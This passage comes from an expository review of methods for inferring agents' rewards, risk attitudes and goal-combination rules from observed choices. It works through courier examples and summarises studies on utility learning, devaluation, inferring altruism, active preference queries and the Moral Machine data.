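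Timonin makes a related criticism of a 2012 study by Li and colleagues, who fitted Choquet integrals to TripAdvisor hotel ratings to find out which features and combinations of features mattered to different groups of travellers. They assumed that a given number of stars meant the same level of satisfaction for location as for cleanliness, and that each extra star added the same amount. Timonin sees no real evidence for the first assumption and thinks the second is often false.

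The alternative is to infer the scales together with the weights. Each preference then involves products of unknown weights and unknown scores, so the search is no longer convex and can get stuck at a poor fit. Timonin knew of only a few attempts, all of which used heuristics on small examples.

Unlimited data would not always help, because the weights and scales are jointly identifiable only if the goals interact enough. To see why, suppose the courier's individual weights are 0.2 and safety stays at 2. Each extra level of speed adds 0.8 until speed reaches 2, and only 0.2 after that. The bend shows that a speed of 2 matches a safety of 2. If the courier simply averages the goals, there is no bend, and

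0.5 × speed + 0.5 × safety = 0.2 × (2.5 × speed) + 0.8 × (0.625 × safety).

The importance of speed could therefore be 0.5 or 0.2, depending on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The same problem can affect part of an objective. Suppose speed interacts with safety, and pay interacts with comfort, but nothing else interacts. Timonin's results imply that the observer can compare the importance of speed and safety, or of pay and comfort, but not of speed and pay. The interaction index between speed and pay is zero under every scale that fits.

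Even a very strong interaction may leave the scales partly unknown. Under the minimum rule, squaring every score (1, 2 and 4) doesn't change the ranking of trips, so the courier's choices can show which level of speed matches which level of safety, but not how far apart the levels are.

### Separating synergy from risk

Aversion to risk can hide synergy when an agent chooses between gambles. With individual weights of 0.2, the courier values (4,4) at 4, (1,1) at 1, and both (4,1) and (1,4) at 1.6. Suppose he dislikes risk, and his utility is −1 divided by this value. Fishburn's test, described earlier, offers him a choice between a coin toss over (4,4) and (1,1) and another over (4,1) and (1,4). Both have an expected utility of −0.625 because his aversion to risk exactly cancels the synergy between his goals. He is therefore indifferent, and his goals appear not to interact.

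If the scales are known, choices between sure trips still reveal the synergy. To measure the attitude to risk, the observer needs choices that involve chance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study the simplest case, in which the demonstrator has one reward, such as money, and chooses a policy to maximise

E[U(total reward)].

Each of H steps brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the utility U of the total reward rises continuously from U(0) = 0 to U(H) = H. A demonstrator is risk-neutral if U is linear, risk-averse if it is concave, and risk-seeking if it is convex.

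Lazzati and Metelli's main example is a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they have already earned €1,000. Economists call this decreasing risk aversion. A square-root utility produces it. If the gamble succeeds 40% of the time, the expected utilities are:

| Earned so far | Take €50 | Gamble |
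|---|---|---|
| €0 | 7.07 | 4.90 |
| €1,000 | 32.40 | 32.54 |

The best action therefore depends on past earnings, as it did for the courier who cared about each day's totals. Lazzati and Metelli also handle this by adding the running total to the state. In a four-step example with utilities between 0 and 4, they show that ignoring past earnings can lower utility by 0.5.

They distinguish three learning problems: finding the utility when the reward is known, finding the reward when the utility is known, and finding both. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of the second that assumes the utility is a straight line. Their results concern the first.

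### Why certainty reveals nothing about the utility

Applying an increasing utility function to the total does not change which sure outcome is best, as in the earlier example of the square-root courier. In an environment without chance, a perfect demonstrator therefore reveals nothing about the utility function.

One gamble dominates another if, for every amount of money, it is at least as likely to pay more than that amount. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem from 1969 that a dominant gamble has at least as high an expected utility under every increasing utility function. An observer can therefore learn about attitudes to risk only from choices in which neither option dominates the other.

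A noisy demonstrator might reveal more, but, as before, only if the noise acts on the utility and not on the money itself.

### Many utilities fit one environment

Even an informative choice usually leaves a large set of compatible utilities, meaning those under which the observed policy is optimal. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, with all the numbers multiplied by 100, the first option pays 0, 25, 75 or 100 with equal probability. The second pays 25 or 75 with equal probability. The demonstrator chooses the first. Since U(0) = 0, this requires

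¼[U(25) + U(75) + U(100)] ≥ ½[U(25) + U(75)], or U(100) ≥ U(25) + U(75).

Now change the second option so that it pays 100 with probability 30% and otherwise nothing. Two utilities that satisfy the condition make opposite predictions:

| | U(25) | U(75) | U(100) | Value of the first option | Value of the new second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility | 1 | 2 | 199 | 50.5 | 59.7 |
| Second utility | 1 | 99 | 199 | 74.75 | 59.7 |

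Lazzati and Metelli prove that the same problem can arise when the payments change but the probabilities don't. The first utility here is odd because it makes 75 hardly better than 25, but the two utilities in their example with new payments differ much less.

Using a utility that is compatible with the behaviour but wrong can also lead to large losses in the original environment. Suppose the demonstrator takes a sure 50 over a 9% chance of 100. If U(50) is 10 and U(100) is about 111, the two options are equally good, so an assistant using this utility might take the gamble. But if the true values are 109.9 for U(50) and 110 for U(100), the gamble is worth only 9.9, and taking it loses 100 units of utility, half the range of 0 to 200. The assistant could avoid this mistake by copying the demonstrator, but copying would not help in a new environment.

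### Using several environments

Varying the odds of a gamble until the demonstrator is indifferent narrows the set of possible utilities, as in the lottery questions described earlier. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who knows all the deterministic optimal policies in every possible environment can identify the utility exactly.

Their proof needs an extra step because no gamble in their setting can offer both the highest possible total and nothing. The two outcomes follow the same first action and so share its reward. With two steps, the highest total is 2, and the observer can link the utilities through three indifferences:

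U(1.5) = 2q₁ + (1 − q₁)·U(1)
U(1) = q₂·U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)·U(0.5)
U(0.5) = q₃·U(1)

Each q is the probability of the better outcome at which the demonstrator is indifferent between the gamble and the sure amount. If all three are 50%, then U(1) = 1, as it is for someone neutral towards risk. If they are 54%, 57% and 71%, then U(1) is about 1.4, which fits a square-root curve. Once the observer knows U(1), one more indifference gives the utility of any other total.

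Real data cover only a few environments, so Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms. The first, CATY-UL, tests whether a proposed utility is compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour. For each environment, it estimates the gap between the best achievable expected utility and the demonstrator's. It accepts the utility if these gaps add up to less than a chosen threshold.

The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility that fits:

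1. Start with a guess and find the best policy under it in each environment.
2. Compare the totals this policy earns with the totals the demonstrator earns.
3. Lower the utility of totals that the policy earns more often than the demonstrator, and raise the utility of those it earns less often.
4. Adjust the result so that the utility never falls as the total rises and is never too steep, then repeat.
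5. Return the average of all the guesses.

Both algorithms round the totals to keep the number of distinct totals manageable, as Peng and colleagues do. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of repetitions in TRACTOR-UL's guarantee by 16.

### Fifteen people and a game of levels

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a game with four levels and five moves. At each move, a player could stay at the same level for a standard payment of €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. The player could instead give up the payment for a one-in-three chance of climbing a level, or take double the payment with a one-in-five chance of falling. The participants said what they would do at different levels, points in the game and earnings so far.

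For ten of the 15, the answer sometimes depended on past earnings, which an ordinary reward that depends only on the level and the move cannot explain. This supports a model with memory, but inconsistent answers could also produce the same pattern.

The researchers then compared four utilities. For each, they calculated what share of the best achievable expected utility a participant would lose by following their stated policy:

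| Utility | Average loss | Participant 2 | Participant 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 28% | 58% | 56% |
| Square root | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Square | 45% | 86% | 88% |
| Fitted to the participant's answers about single lotteries | 22% | 76% | 2% |

The measure is biased towards concave utilities, so the square root having the lowest average loss does not necessarily mean that the participants disliked risk. A policy that always earned half as much as the best one would lose 50% under the straight line, 29% under the square root and 75% under the square, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

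The last row shows whether attitudes measured with simple lotteries carry over to a longer problem. They did for participant 10 but not for participant 2. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may be unable to apply their attitude towards a single gamble to a sequence of five moves, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. For participants 4 and 11, none of the four utilities gave a loss above 1%, so their behaviour was not enough to choose between the four.

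The researchers also ran TRACTOR-UL on participant 10's answers, starting from three different utilities. The resulting curves had similar shapes but different positions, as expected when many utilities fit the answers.

### Learning the reward and the utility together

When both the reward and the utility function are unknown, an error in one can offset an error in the other. Suppose each delivery has one of three outcomes. One courier assigns them rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and has a utility equal to the square root of the day's total reward. Another assigns them rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and is risk-neutral. On days with one delivery, both couriers have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three outcomes, so they make the same choices between all gambles.

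Days with two deliveries can tell them apart, even without uncertainty. The first courier prefers a day with one excellent and one worthless delivery (utility √4 = 2) to a day with two middling ones (utility √2 ≈ 1.41). The second courier is indifferent, because both days total 2. In principle, an observer could use choices that involve no chance to learn how rewards add up over the day, and then use gambles to learn the utility of the total.

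Lazzati and Metelli leave the problem of learning rewards and risk attitudes together in their model to future work. They describe several earlier methods that learn both under different assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues (2017) and Singh and colleagues (2018) studied environments in which, at each stage, the same random event affects every action. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) used a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice, but assumed that the demonstrator ignores past earnings.

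Other studies assume the attitude to risk and learn only the reward. Wu and colleagues infer a probability distribution of rewards for each action, but they fix the risk measure before each run. In most of their experiments, the learner tries to maximise the average of its worst 5% of returns. If the demonstrator's attitude to risk differs from the assumed one, the method may wrongly attribute the difference to the rewards.

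It also matters whether the utility applies to the total or to each step. A courier who takes the square root of each delivery's reward and then adds the results turns rewards of 0, 1 and 4 into 0, 1 and 2. He behaves exactly like the second courier above, on days of any length. An observer could call him risk-averse only by already knowing the original rewards, for example because they were sums of money.

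## Which experiments separate the components?

Many of the ambiguities above arise because the demonstrator faced only certain choices. An experimenter can add the missing choices by changing the available options, the value of an outcome, the demonstrator's companions or the question asked. Each kind of change reveals something different and relies on its own assumptions.

### Changing the options

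If every fast road in a city is also dangerous, nobody can tell from a courier's choices how much he cares about speed and how much about danger. A factorial experiment avoids this problem by offering every combination of levels. Three components at two levels each require eight trips, and each additional component doubles the number, so ten components would require 1,024.

Experimenters therefore often use only part of the full set, which can confuse an interaction with something else. Suppose speed and safety can each be 1 or 4, and a trip can be comfortable or not. To save effort, an experimenter offers only the four trips in which comfort is high exactly when speed and safety match. One courier multiplies speed and safety and ignores comfort. Another uses a weighted sum:

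2.5 × speed + 2.5 × safety + 4.5 if comfortable − 8.5

| Speed, safety | Comfortable? | Offered? | Multiplying courier | Adding courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 1 | no | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 4 | no | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 4 | yes | yes | 16 | 16 |
| 1, 1 | no | no | 1 | −3.5 |
| 4, 1 | yes | no | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1, 4 | yes | no | 4 | 8.5 |
| 4, 4 | no | no | 16 | 11.5 |

The two couriers value all four offered trips identically. To estimate the effect of comfort, the experimenter subtracts the average value of the uncomfortable trips from that of the comfortable ones:

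(1 + 16)/2 − (4 + 4)/2 = 4.5

But this difference is also half the interaction contrast between speed and safety, (16 − 4 − 4 + 1)/2. The two effects are therefore confounded, and more data on the same four trips would not separate them. In the other four trips, the same subtraction gives −4.5 for the multiplying courier and 4.5 for the adding one. Averaging over all eight trips gives the true effects of comfort, 0 and 4.5 respectively.

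With more components, a partial design can be safer. For five two-level components, 16 well-chosen trips out of the 32 possible are enough to estimate each component's own effect and each interaction between two components separately, as long as no three or more components interact. For ten components, 128 trips are enough under the same assumption.

The experimenter also has to repeat each choice. In the earlier example with σ = 4, the effect of speed on the log-odds of taking the safer trip reaches twice its standard error after about 21 choices at each speed for the multiplying courier, and about 61 for the courier using the minimum rule. Testing only two speeds also doesn't show how the courier chooses at speeds between them.

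### Changing what an outcome is worth

An experimenter can also keep the options the same, make one outcome less attractive, and see which actions change. Psychologists who study animal learning call this devaluation. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind for free. They then paired one of the two kinds with an injection that caused nausea. In a later test the lever delivered nothing, and rats pressed it less if the pellets they had worked for were the kind paired with nausea.

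The test delivers no food because rats that still received the spoiled pellets could learn from each one to press less. When no pellets arrive, a drop in pressing shows that the rats were already using what they knew about which action leads to which outcome.

Devaluation can also reveal a combination rule, because it fixes one component while the other varies. Suppose a courier chooses between a trip with safety 4 and one with safety 1, with σ = 4. The experimenter can satisfy his wish for speed in advance, so that every trip counts as having speed 4. Or the experimenter can spoil speed, so that every trip counts as having speed 1, or even 0. The table shows how often he takes the safer trip:

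| Combination rule | Speed counts as 4 | Speed counts as 1 | Speed counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Product | 95% | 68% | 50% |
| Minimum | 68% | 50% | 50% |

The adding courier's concern for safety doesn't depend on speed, but spoiling speed weakens or removes that concern in the other two couriers. An observer who saw only the last column might conclude that those two had never cared about safety, or that the treatment had made them careless.

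Devaluation can also resolve some of the ambiguity from potential shaping. A bonus for speed could not distinguish the three couriers who all delivered fast 73% of the time. If being ahead of schedule loses its value, they deliver fast 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, as they did under the new scheduling.

The experimenter has to know which outcome to devalue and be able to devalue it without affecting anything else. A demonstrator may keep taking an action out of habit after its outcome has lost its value, so an unchanged action doesn't prove that the outcome never mattered.

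### Changing the company

Demonstrators who share components but weigh them differently can also provide the missing variation. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents who care about their own reward and about other people's. In a group g of n agents, agent i's overall reward is

R_i = r_i + [λ_i/(n − 1)] × (sum of the others' r_k).

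Here r_i is the agent's own "intrinsic" reward, and λ_i is its level of altruism. This level is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for an agent that gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and negative for a spiteful agent.

A simplified example shows why changing the group helps. Ann and a colleague take turns with a van. Refuelling it costs Ann c and benefits only the next driver. If a full tank is worth b to that driver, and Ann follows logit choice with σ = 1 and no discounting, her log-odds of refuelling are λb − c. With Ben, for whom a full tank is worth 2, she refuels half the time. She could be selfish and not mind refuelling (λ = 0, c = 0), or be fairly altruistic and find it a nuisance (λ = 1, c = 2). With Cara, for whom a full tank is worth 4, she refuels 73% of the time. The two equations

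2λ − c = 0 and 4λ − c = 1

then give λ = 0.5 and c = 1.

In the example, the observer already knows what a full tank is worth to Ben and Cara, but Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can infer everyone's rewards together. If there is one more agent than a group can hold, and the observer sees each agent in two groups, three groups are enough to recover every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Each agent's two groups must create sufficiently different dynamics, which they check with a matrix rank test like the one Rolland and colleagues use for separate environments.

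They assume that agents know one another's rewards, that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, and that the agents' policies form an equilibrium in which each is a logit response to the others. They also assume a weighted sum, which could be tested by adding a third colleague, Dan, to the van example. If a full tank is worth 6 to Dan, the weighted sum predicts that Ann refuels 88% of the time. A lower rate might mean that her concern for others levels off, or that she likes Dan less.

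Their main experiment used random three-player games with 512 states. They scaled errors so that random guessing would score 1. With the same number of demonstrations, their best method's error for altruism was 0.35 when it observed one group and 0.02 when it observed four. For another of their methods, which assumes equilibrium behaviour, the error fell only from 0.06 to 0.04, so the benefit of extra groups depends on the method.

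They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering and one for both, and all were slightly spiteful or indifferent to each other. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in estimating altruism from 0.076 to 0.008. They then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner whose level of altruism could be set. With rewards inferred by their method, raising the partner's altruism helped the other chef about as much as it would have with the true rewards. With rewards from an older method, which had not separated them correctly, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the other chef and was sometimes harmful.

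### Asking about one goal at a time

If people can answer questions, the experimenter can ask them which of two trips is faster and, separately, which is safer. The experimenter can also ask which trip is better if safety has a weight of 70% and speed has a weight of 30%.

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) prove, under several assumptions, that a teacher's comparisons under every weighting of the goals are enough to find the whole Pareto front if it is convex. If it isn't convex, comparisons on each goal separately are still enough. For example, if three behaviours score (4,1), (2,2) and (1,4) on speed and safety, comparing them on each goal separately shows that neither of the others beats (2,2) on both, although no weighted sum would pick it. The assumptions include a teacher who can compare any two clips of behaviour under any weights.

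Answers about a single goal rank the trips on that component, but they show how far apart the trips are only if the teacher's inconsistency provides a scale. They also don't show how the goals combine, so the experimenter still needs choices that involve both goals.

Mu and colleagues tested a program that learned from comparisons under stated weights. In each round of feedback, a simulated teacher compared 300 pairs of clips under each of ten sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. In a task with six nutrients, the resulting policies did as well on average as those of a program given the true rewards. In simulated energy management and motorway driving, they did better, probably because the learned rewards were easier to train on. The comparisons can't have contained more information about the rewards than the true rewards did, since the teacher calculated its answers from them. These results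 therefore measure performance and are only weak evidence of how accurately the program recovered the components.

Adikari and colleagues measured how accurately their system, LEMUR, learns a separate reward for each teacher. Across individual states, the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.95 for a simulated hopping robot, 0.71 for a running one and 0.52 for an arm closing a drawer. When the teachers' conflicting answers were pooled into one reward, training made almost no progress. LEMUR still performed reasonably well when the researchers reversed up to 15% of the answers, and 260 comparisons per teacher were enough for adequate policies on the running task. In a small test with people, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour.

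However, each teacher's reward can itself be a mixture. On the running task, teacher A's reward was 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × energy saving, and teacher B's was the reverse. If both learned rewards are on the same scale, one can recover the components by solving two equations:

speed = 3A − 2B and energy saving = 3B − 2A.

If A and B have independent errors of equal size, the error in each component is about 3.6 times as large. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is only 1.13 times as large. So teachers who disagree strongly, or who each judge a single goal, are much more useful for separating components. LEMUR's policies stayed close to the best achievable when the researchers increased the disagreement in this way.

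Varying the weights in the questions, as LEMUR does, can separate the components within one teacher's answers. But a version that learned only a single total for each teacher also produced good compromises, so good policies aren't evidence that a system has found the components. LEMUR gives people a range of policies to choose from instead of learning how to weigh the teachers against each other. It also worked with a non-linear rule that favoured the worse-off teacher, but the researchers chose that rule themselves.

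### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Since answers are expensive, an experimenter may want to ask the most informative question each time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a way to do this:

1. Start with a probability for each hypothesis about the demonstrator's reward.
2. For every possible question, calculate how much the answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the hypotheses.
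3. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeat.

They show that the expected reduction is

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true hypothesis).

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The second term is high when the demonstrator finds the question hard, so a good question is easy for the demonstrator but has an answer the observer can't predict.

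Suppose the observer thinks the sum, the product and the minimum equally likely, and assumes logit choice with σ = 1. The middle columns show how often a courier with each rule would choose the first trip:

| Question | Sum | Product | Minimum | Uncertainty about the answer | Remaining uncertainty | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1) or (2,2)? | 73% | 50% | 27% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
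| (4,1) or (1,1)? | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| (4,4) or (1,1)? | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 95% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The courier's answer to the question in the top row is the hardest to predict, mostly because he is nearly indifferent between the options. But the middle question is almost twice as informative as the top one. If he chooses (1,1), the probability of the minimum rule rises from 33% to 84%. If he chooses (4,1), it falls to 21%.

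Bıyık and colleagues compared this method with "volume removal", a popular alternative that tries to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. They prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical clips, from which nobody could learn anything. In four simulated tasks, choosing questions by expected information led to faster learning. They also tested both methods on people, 15 with two simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Participants found the questions chosen by expected information easier to answer. In the simulations, they also preferred the resulting behaviour.

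Planning only one question ahead can yield 95% of the information from the best possible sequence, but takes about three times as many questions. The experimenter can also subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected information, and stop when no question scores above zero.

The experiments assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) extends the approach to rewards with no fixed form, which can include interactions between features. This flexibility leaves more to learn, and each comparison between two options still provides at most 1 bit of information.

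An experimenter can choose environments in a similar way. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment in which the observer's current beliefs would lead to the worst performance. For each environment, they find the policy with the smallest expected loss over the rewards the observer still considers possible, then pick the environment where that loss is largest.

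In one experiment, a simulated demonstrator's objective was to reach the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, it always went to the same goal, so its paths never revealed the other two. The observing program therefore moved the walls after each round. After seeing two paths in each of three mazes, the program had found all three goals and all the strips of lava. Three random mazes revealed less, partly because some had no route to any goal.

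The advantage over random environments was less consistent in tasks with continuous movement. The researchers trained policies on the inferred rewards and tested them in new environments, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the demonstrator's:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
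| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Variety helped in nearly every case, while careful choice clearly helped in only two. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect performance. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but their method is not designed to separate two combination rules that lead to the same policies in every available environment.

### When the true rule is not on the list

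Adaptive methods choose questions that are informative if one of the observer's hypotheses is true. If none is, those questions can make the estimate worse. Suppose the value of a road to a courier is the square of its speed, measured from 0 to 1, but the observer assumes a straight line. The best way to estimate a straight line is to test only the slowest and fastest roads. The resulting line is exactly right at those two speeds and too high at every speed in between. Its average squared error over all speeds is 1/30, compared with 1/180 for the best line fitted to evenly spread speeds. Repeating the tests at the two extremes, which seem the most informative, would never reveal the mistake.

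Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found the same problem in a simulated study of preferences. In each trial, a simulated person accepted or rejected a gamble with a possible gain and a possible loss. The program modelled people as maximising expected utility. When the simulated people did so, choosing gambles adaptively led to accurate predictions sooner than choosing them at random. When they followed cumulative prospect theory instead, adaptive selection led to worse predictions than random selection. This disadvantage was generally larger the further the simulated behaviour was from the program's assumptions.

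A similar mistake can happen with combination rules. Suppose a courier gives strict priority to safety, but the observer considers only the sum, the product and the minimum. The observer asks the top two questions in the earlier table 20 times each. The courier always chooses (2,2) over (4,1), and always chooses (4,1) over (1,1). Bayes' rule then makes the observer more than 99% sure that the courier multiplies. Yet a courier who multiplies is indifferent between (4,1) and (2,2), and would choose (2,2) all 20 times only about once in a million tries. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on the observer's list, so a hypothesis can get a high probability even if it fits the choices badly.

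Sloman and colleagues recommend testing whether the assumed model fits and mixing in some exploratory trials. They also found that overestimating the noise reduces the problem, though the observer then learns more slowly.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the prediction error into three parts. The first is the error of the best available hypothesis, the second is the distance between that hypothesis and the one the observer has learned, and the third depends on whether these two errors are in the same direction or partly cancel. In the straight-line example, the first two parts are 1/180 and 5/180, so most of the error comes from the choice of roads. The third is zero there, but need not be in non-linear models. Tang and colleagues propose choosing data that are informative, resemble the cases the observer will need to predict, and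 shift the estimate in the direction that offsets the model's bias. In their experiments, this method did better than methods that pursued only the first two aims.

### Three roads that separate five rules

Suppose an experimenter wants to know which of five rules a courier follows: the sum, the product, the minimum, strict priority for safety, or speed provided that safety is at least 2. The experimenter has already measured speed and safety, perhaps by asking about one at a time. The courier makes one delivery a day, so that he can't make up for a dangerous trip with a careful one later that day. His usual road is (4,4), and each day the experimenter offers one alternative. The alternatives trade one goal for the other in different ways:

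| Combination rule | Much faster but dangerous: (20,1) | Faster and less safe: (7,2) | Safer but very slow: (1,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | switches (21 against 8) | switches (9 against 8) | stays (6 against 8) |
| Product | switches (20 against 16) | stays (14 against 16) | stays (5 against 16) |
| Minimum | stays (1 against 4) | stays (2 against 4) | stays (1 against 4) |
| Strict priority for safety | stays | stays | switches |
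| Speed, if safety is at least 2 | stays | switches | stays |

No two rows are the same, so three choices identify the rule if the courier never makes mistakes. Two choices fixed in advance could not, because two choices between pairs of roads have only four possible patterns of answers and there are five rules. But an experimenter who offers the choices one at a time can sometimes stop after two. The experimenter offers (7,2) first and (20,1) second. If the courier switches to (7,2), he follows either the sum or the constraint, and his second choice shows which. If he stays the first time and then switches to (20,1), he multiplies. If he stays both times, the experimenter needs to offer (1,5) to separate the remaining two rules. If all five rules are equally likely, this takes 2.4 questions on average, which is the lowest average possible with questions about pairs of roads.

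The smallest possible experiment is a single choice from a longer list. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes several kinds of feedback that go beyond pairs, including choosing the best of many options. In this case, five roads are enough:

| Road | Rule that makes it the best |
|---|---|
| (20,1) | Sum |
| (8,4) | Product |
| (5,5) | Minimum |
| (1,6) | Strict priority for safety |
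| (12,2) | Speed, if safety is at least 2 |

A single choice can point to the wrong rule if the courier is noisy. Under logit choice with σ = 1, a courier who follows the minimum rule picks (5,5) 69% of the time, but 25% of the time he picks (8,4), which makes him look as if he multiplies the components. Pairs need repetition too, because a courier who adds the components switches to (7,2) only 73% of the time. If the experimenter offers him that choice nine times and goes by the majority, the result will be wrong about 7% of the time. With 15 offers, this falls to about 3%.

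Whether the three alternatives separate the five rules also depends on the rules' details. If the courier's limit on safety were 3 instead of 2, he would stay on his usual road every time, like a courier who follows the minimum rule. Offering (7,3) would distinguish them, because only the courier with the limit would switch. If he added speed and safety but counted safety ten times as much, his choices would match those of a courier with strict priority. To distinguish these two, the experimenter would have to offer a much faster dangerous road. At a speed of 35, only the courier who adds would switch.

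## What has been found in people and animals?

Researchers who infer the goals of people and animals usually have little data on each individual and many possible situations to account for. To make the problem manageable, most assume that goals combine as a weighted sum and estimate the weights, but few test whether that assumption is right.

### Targets, obstacles and a path

Modular inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent values each action separately for each of its goals and then adds the results. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, developed it as a way to study how people walk, and tested it on an avatar, a simulated walker. The avatar had three goals: approaching targets, avoiding obstacles and staying on a walkway. Its value for an action a was

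Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s₁, a) + w₂Q₂(s₂, a) + w₃Q₃(s₃, a).

Here s₁ is the part of the situation that matters for targets, Q₁ is what the action would be worth if reaching a target had a reward of 1 and nothing else mattered, and w₁ is the weight on targets. The other terms are defined the same way, and the weights sum to 1. The avatar follows logit choice, and the observer looks for the weights that best explain its steps. Modelling the three goals separately takes 121 states each, or 363 in all, while modelling every combination would take more than 1.7 million.

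One 40-metre walk of 300 steps was enough to recover the weights with an average error of about 0.02. The error stayed below 0.15 for nearly all possible sets of weights. An avatar with weight only on obstacles went in a different direction each time, although its weights stayed the same, so averaging its paths would have hidden its goal.

These results show that the method can find the weights of an agent that adds its goals together, but not whether people add theirs, because the avatar was designed to do so. The likelihood formula is also wrong, because it calculates choice probabilities separately for each goal and then multiplies them. Suppose one goal favours going left by 1 and another favours going right by 1. The avatar should go each way half the time, but the formula gives each direction a probability of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 20%, so the two add up to only about 40%.

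Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, used a formula without this problem and applied the approach to people. Twenty-five students wore headsets and walked through a virtual room with a path, 12 targets and 12 obstacles. Each student did four walks under each of four instructions: follow the path only, follow it and avoid the obstacles, follow it and collect the targets, or do all three. For each goal, the researchers estimated a reward r and a discount factor γ. An object at distance d contributed r × γ^d to the value of a step, and the formula added up the contributions of all the objects.

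The researchers fitted the model to three of a student's walks and predicted the fourth. When students had all three goals, the predicted direction was off by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a standard method that did not separate the goals. But a version that gave every relevant goal a reward of the same size and estimated only the discount factors was off by 30 degrees, so good predictions are weak evidence that the estimated rewards are accurate.

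Zhang and colleagues also made an indirect check for interaction. They took the weight on targets from the walks without an instruction to avoid obstacles, and the weight on obstacles from the walks without an instruction to collect targets. They then compared these with the weights from the walks with all three goals:

| Source of the weights | Targets | Obstacles | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks with two goals, combined | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
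| Walks with three goals | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

Telling people to avoid obstacles did not noticeably change how much targets counted relative to the other goals. This is what we would expect if people add the values of their goals, although averaging over 25 people could hide changes in opposite directions. The result also doesn't show whether a nearby obstacle makes a target less appealing. Testing this would require comparing the same turn with only a target, only an obstacle, both, and neither. Zhang and colleagues assume throughout that the values add, and leave open whether another rule, such as attending to only some of the goals, would fit better.

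Rothkopf and Ballard cite more direct support from a 2009 study by Gershman and colleagues, in which people chose with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each hand. A model that learned a value for each hand's movement described their choices better than one that did not separate the hands. But valuing the hands separately was sensible because the rewards were separate. People might still combine goals differently when one goal affects the value of another.

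### Fifteen million moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine, a website, asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups were drawn from 20 kinds of character, including girls, female doctors and dogs.

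Their starting model added up a weight for each character in a group, then subtracted a penalty if the group was crossing illegally and another if the car had to swerve to save it. This model had 22 parameters. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters, which could combine the same information in any way. They looked for the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most, added a feature to the simple model to explain the difference, and repeated the process.

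Comparing the simple model with the raw data would have been misleading, because the largest errors in a data set this large are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network had learned from all of these dilemmas, so the outlier had little effect on its predictions.

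The table shows how often each model predicted a decision correctly:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights on characters only | 71.9% |
| Plus penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 75.6% |
| Plus six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of three features | 76.8% |
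| Neural network | 76.8% |

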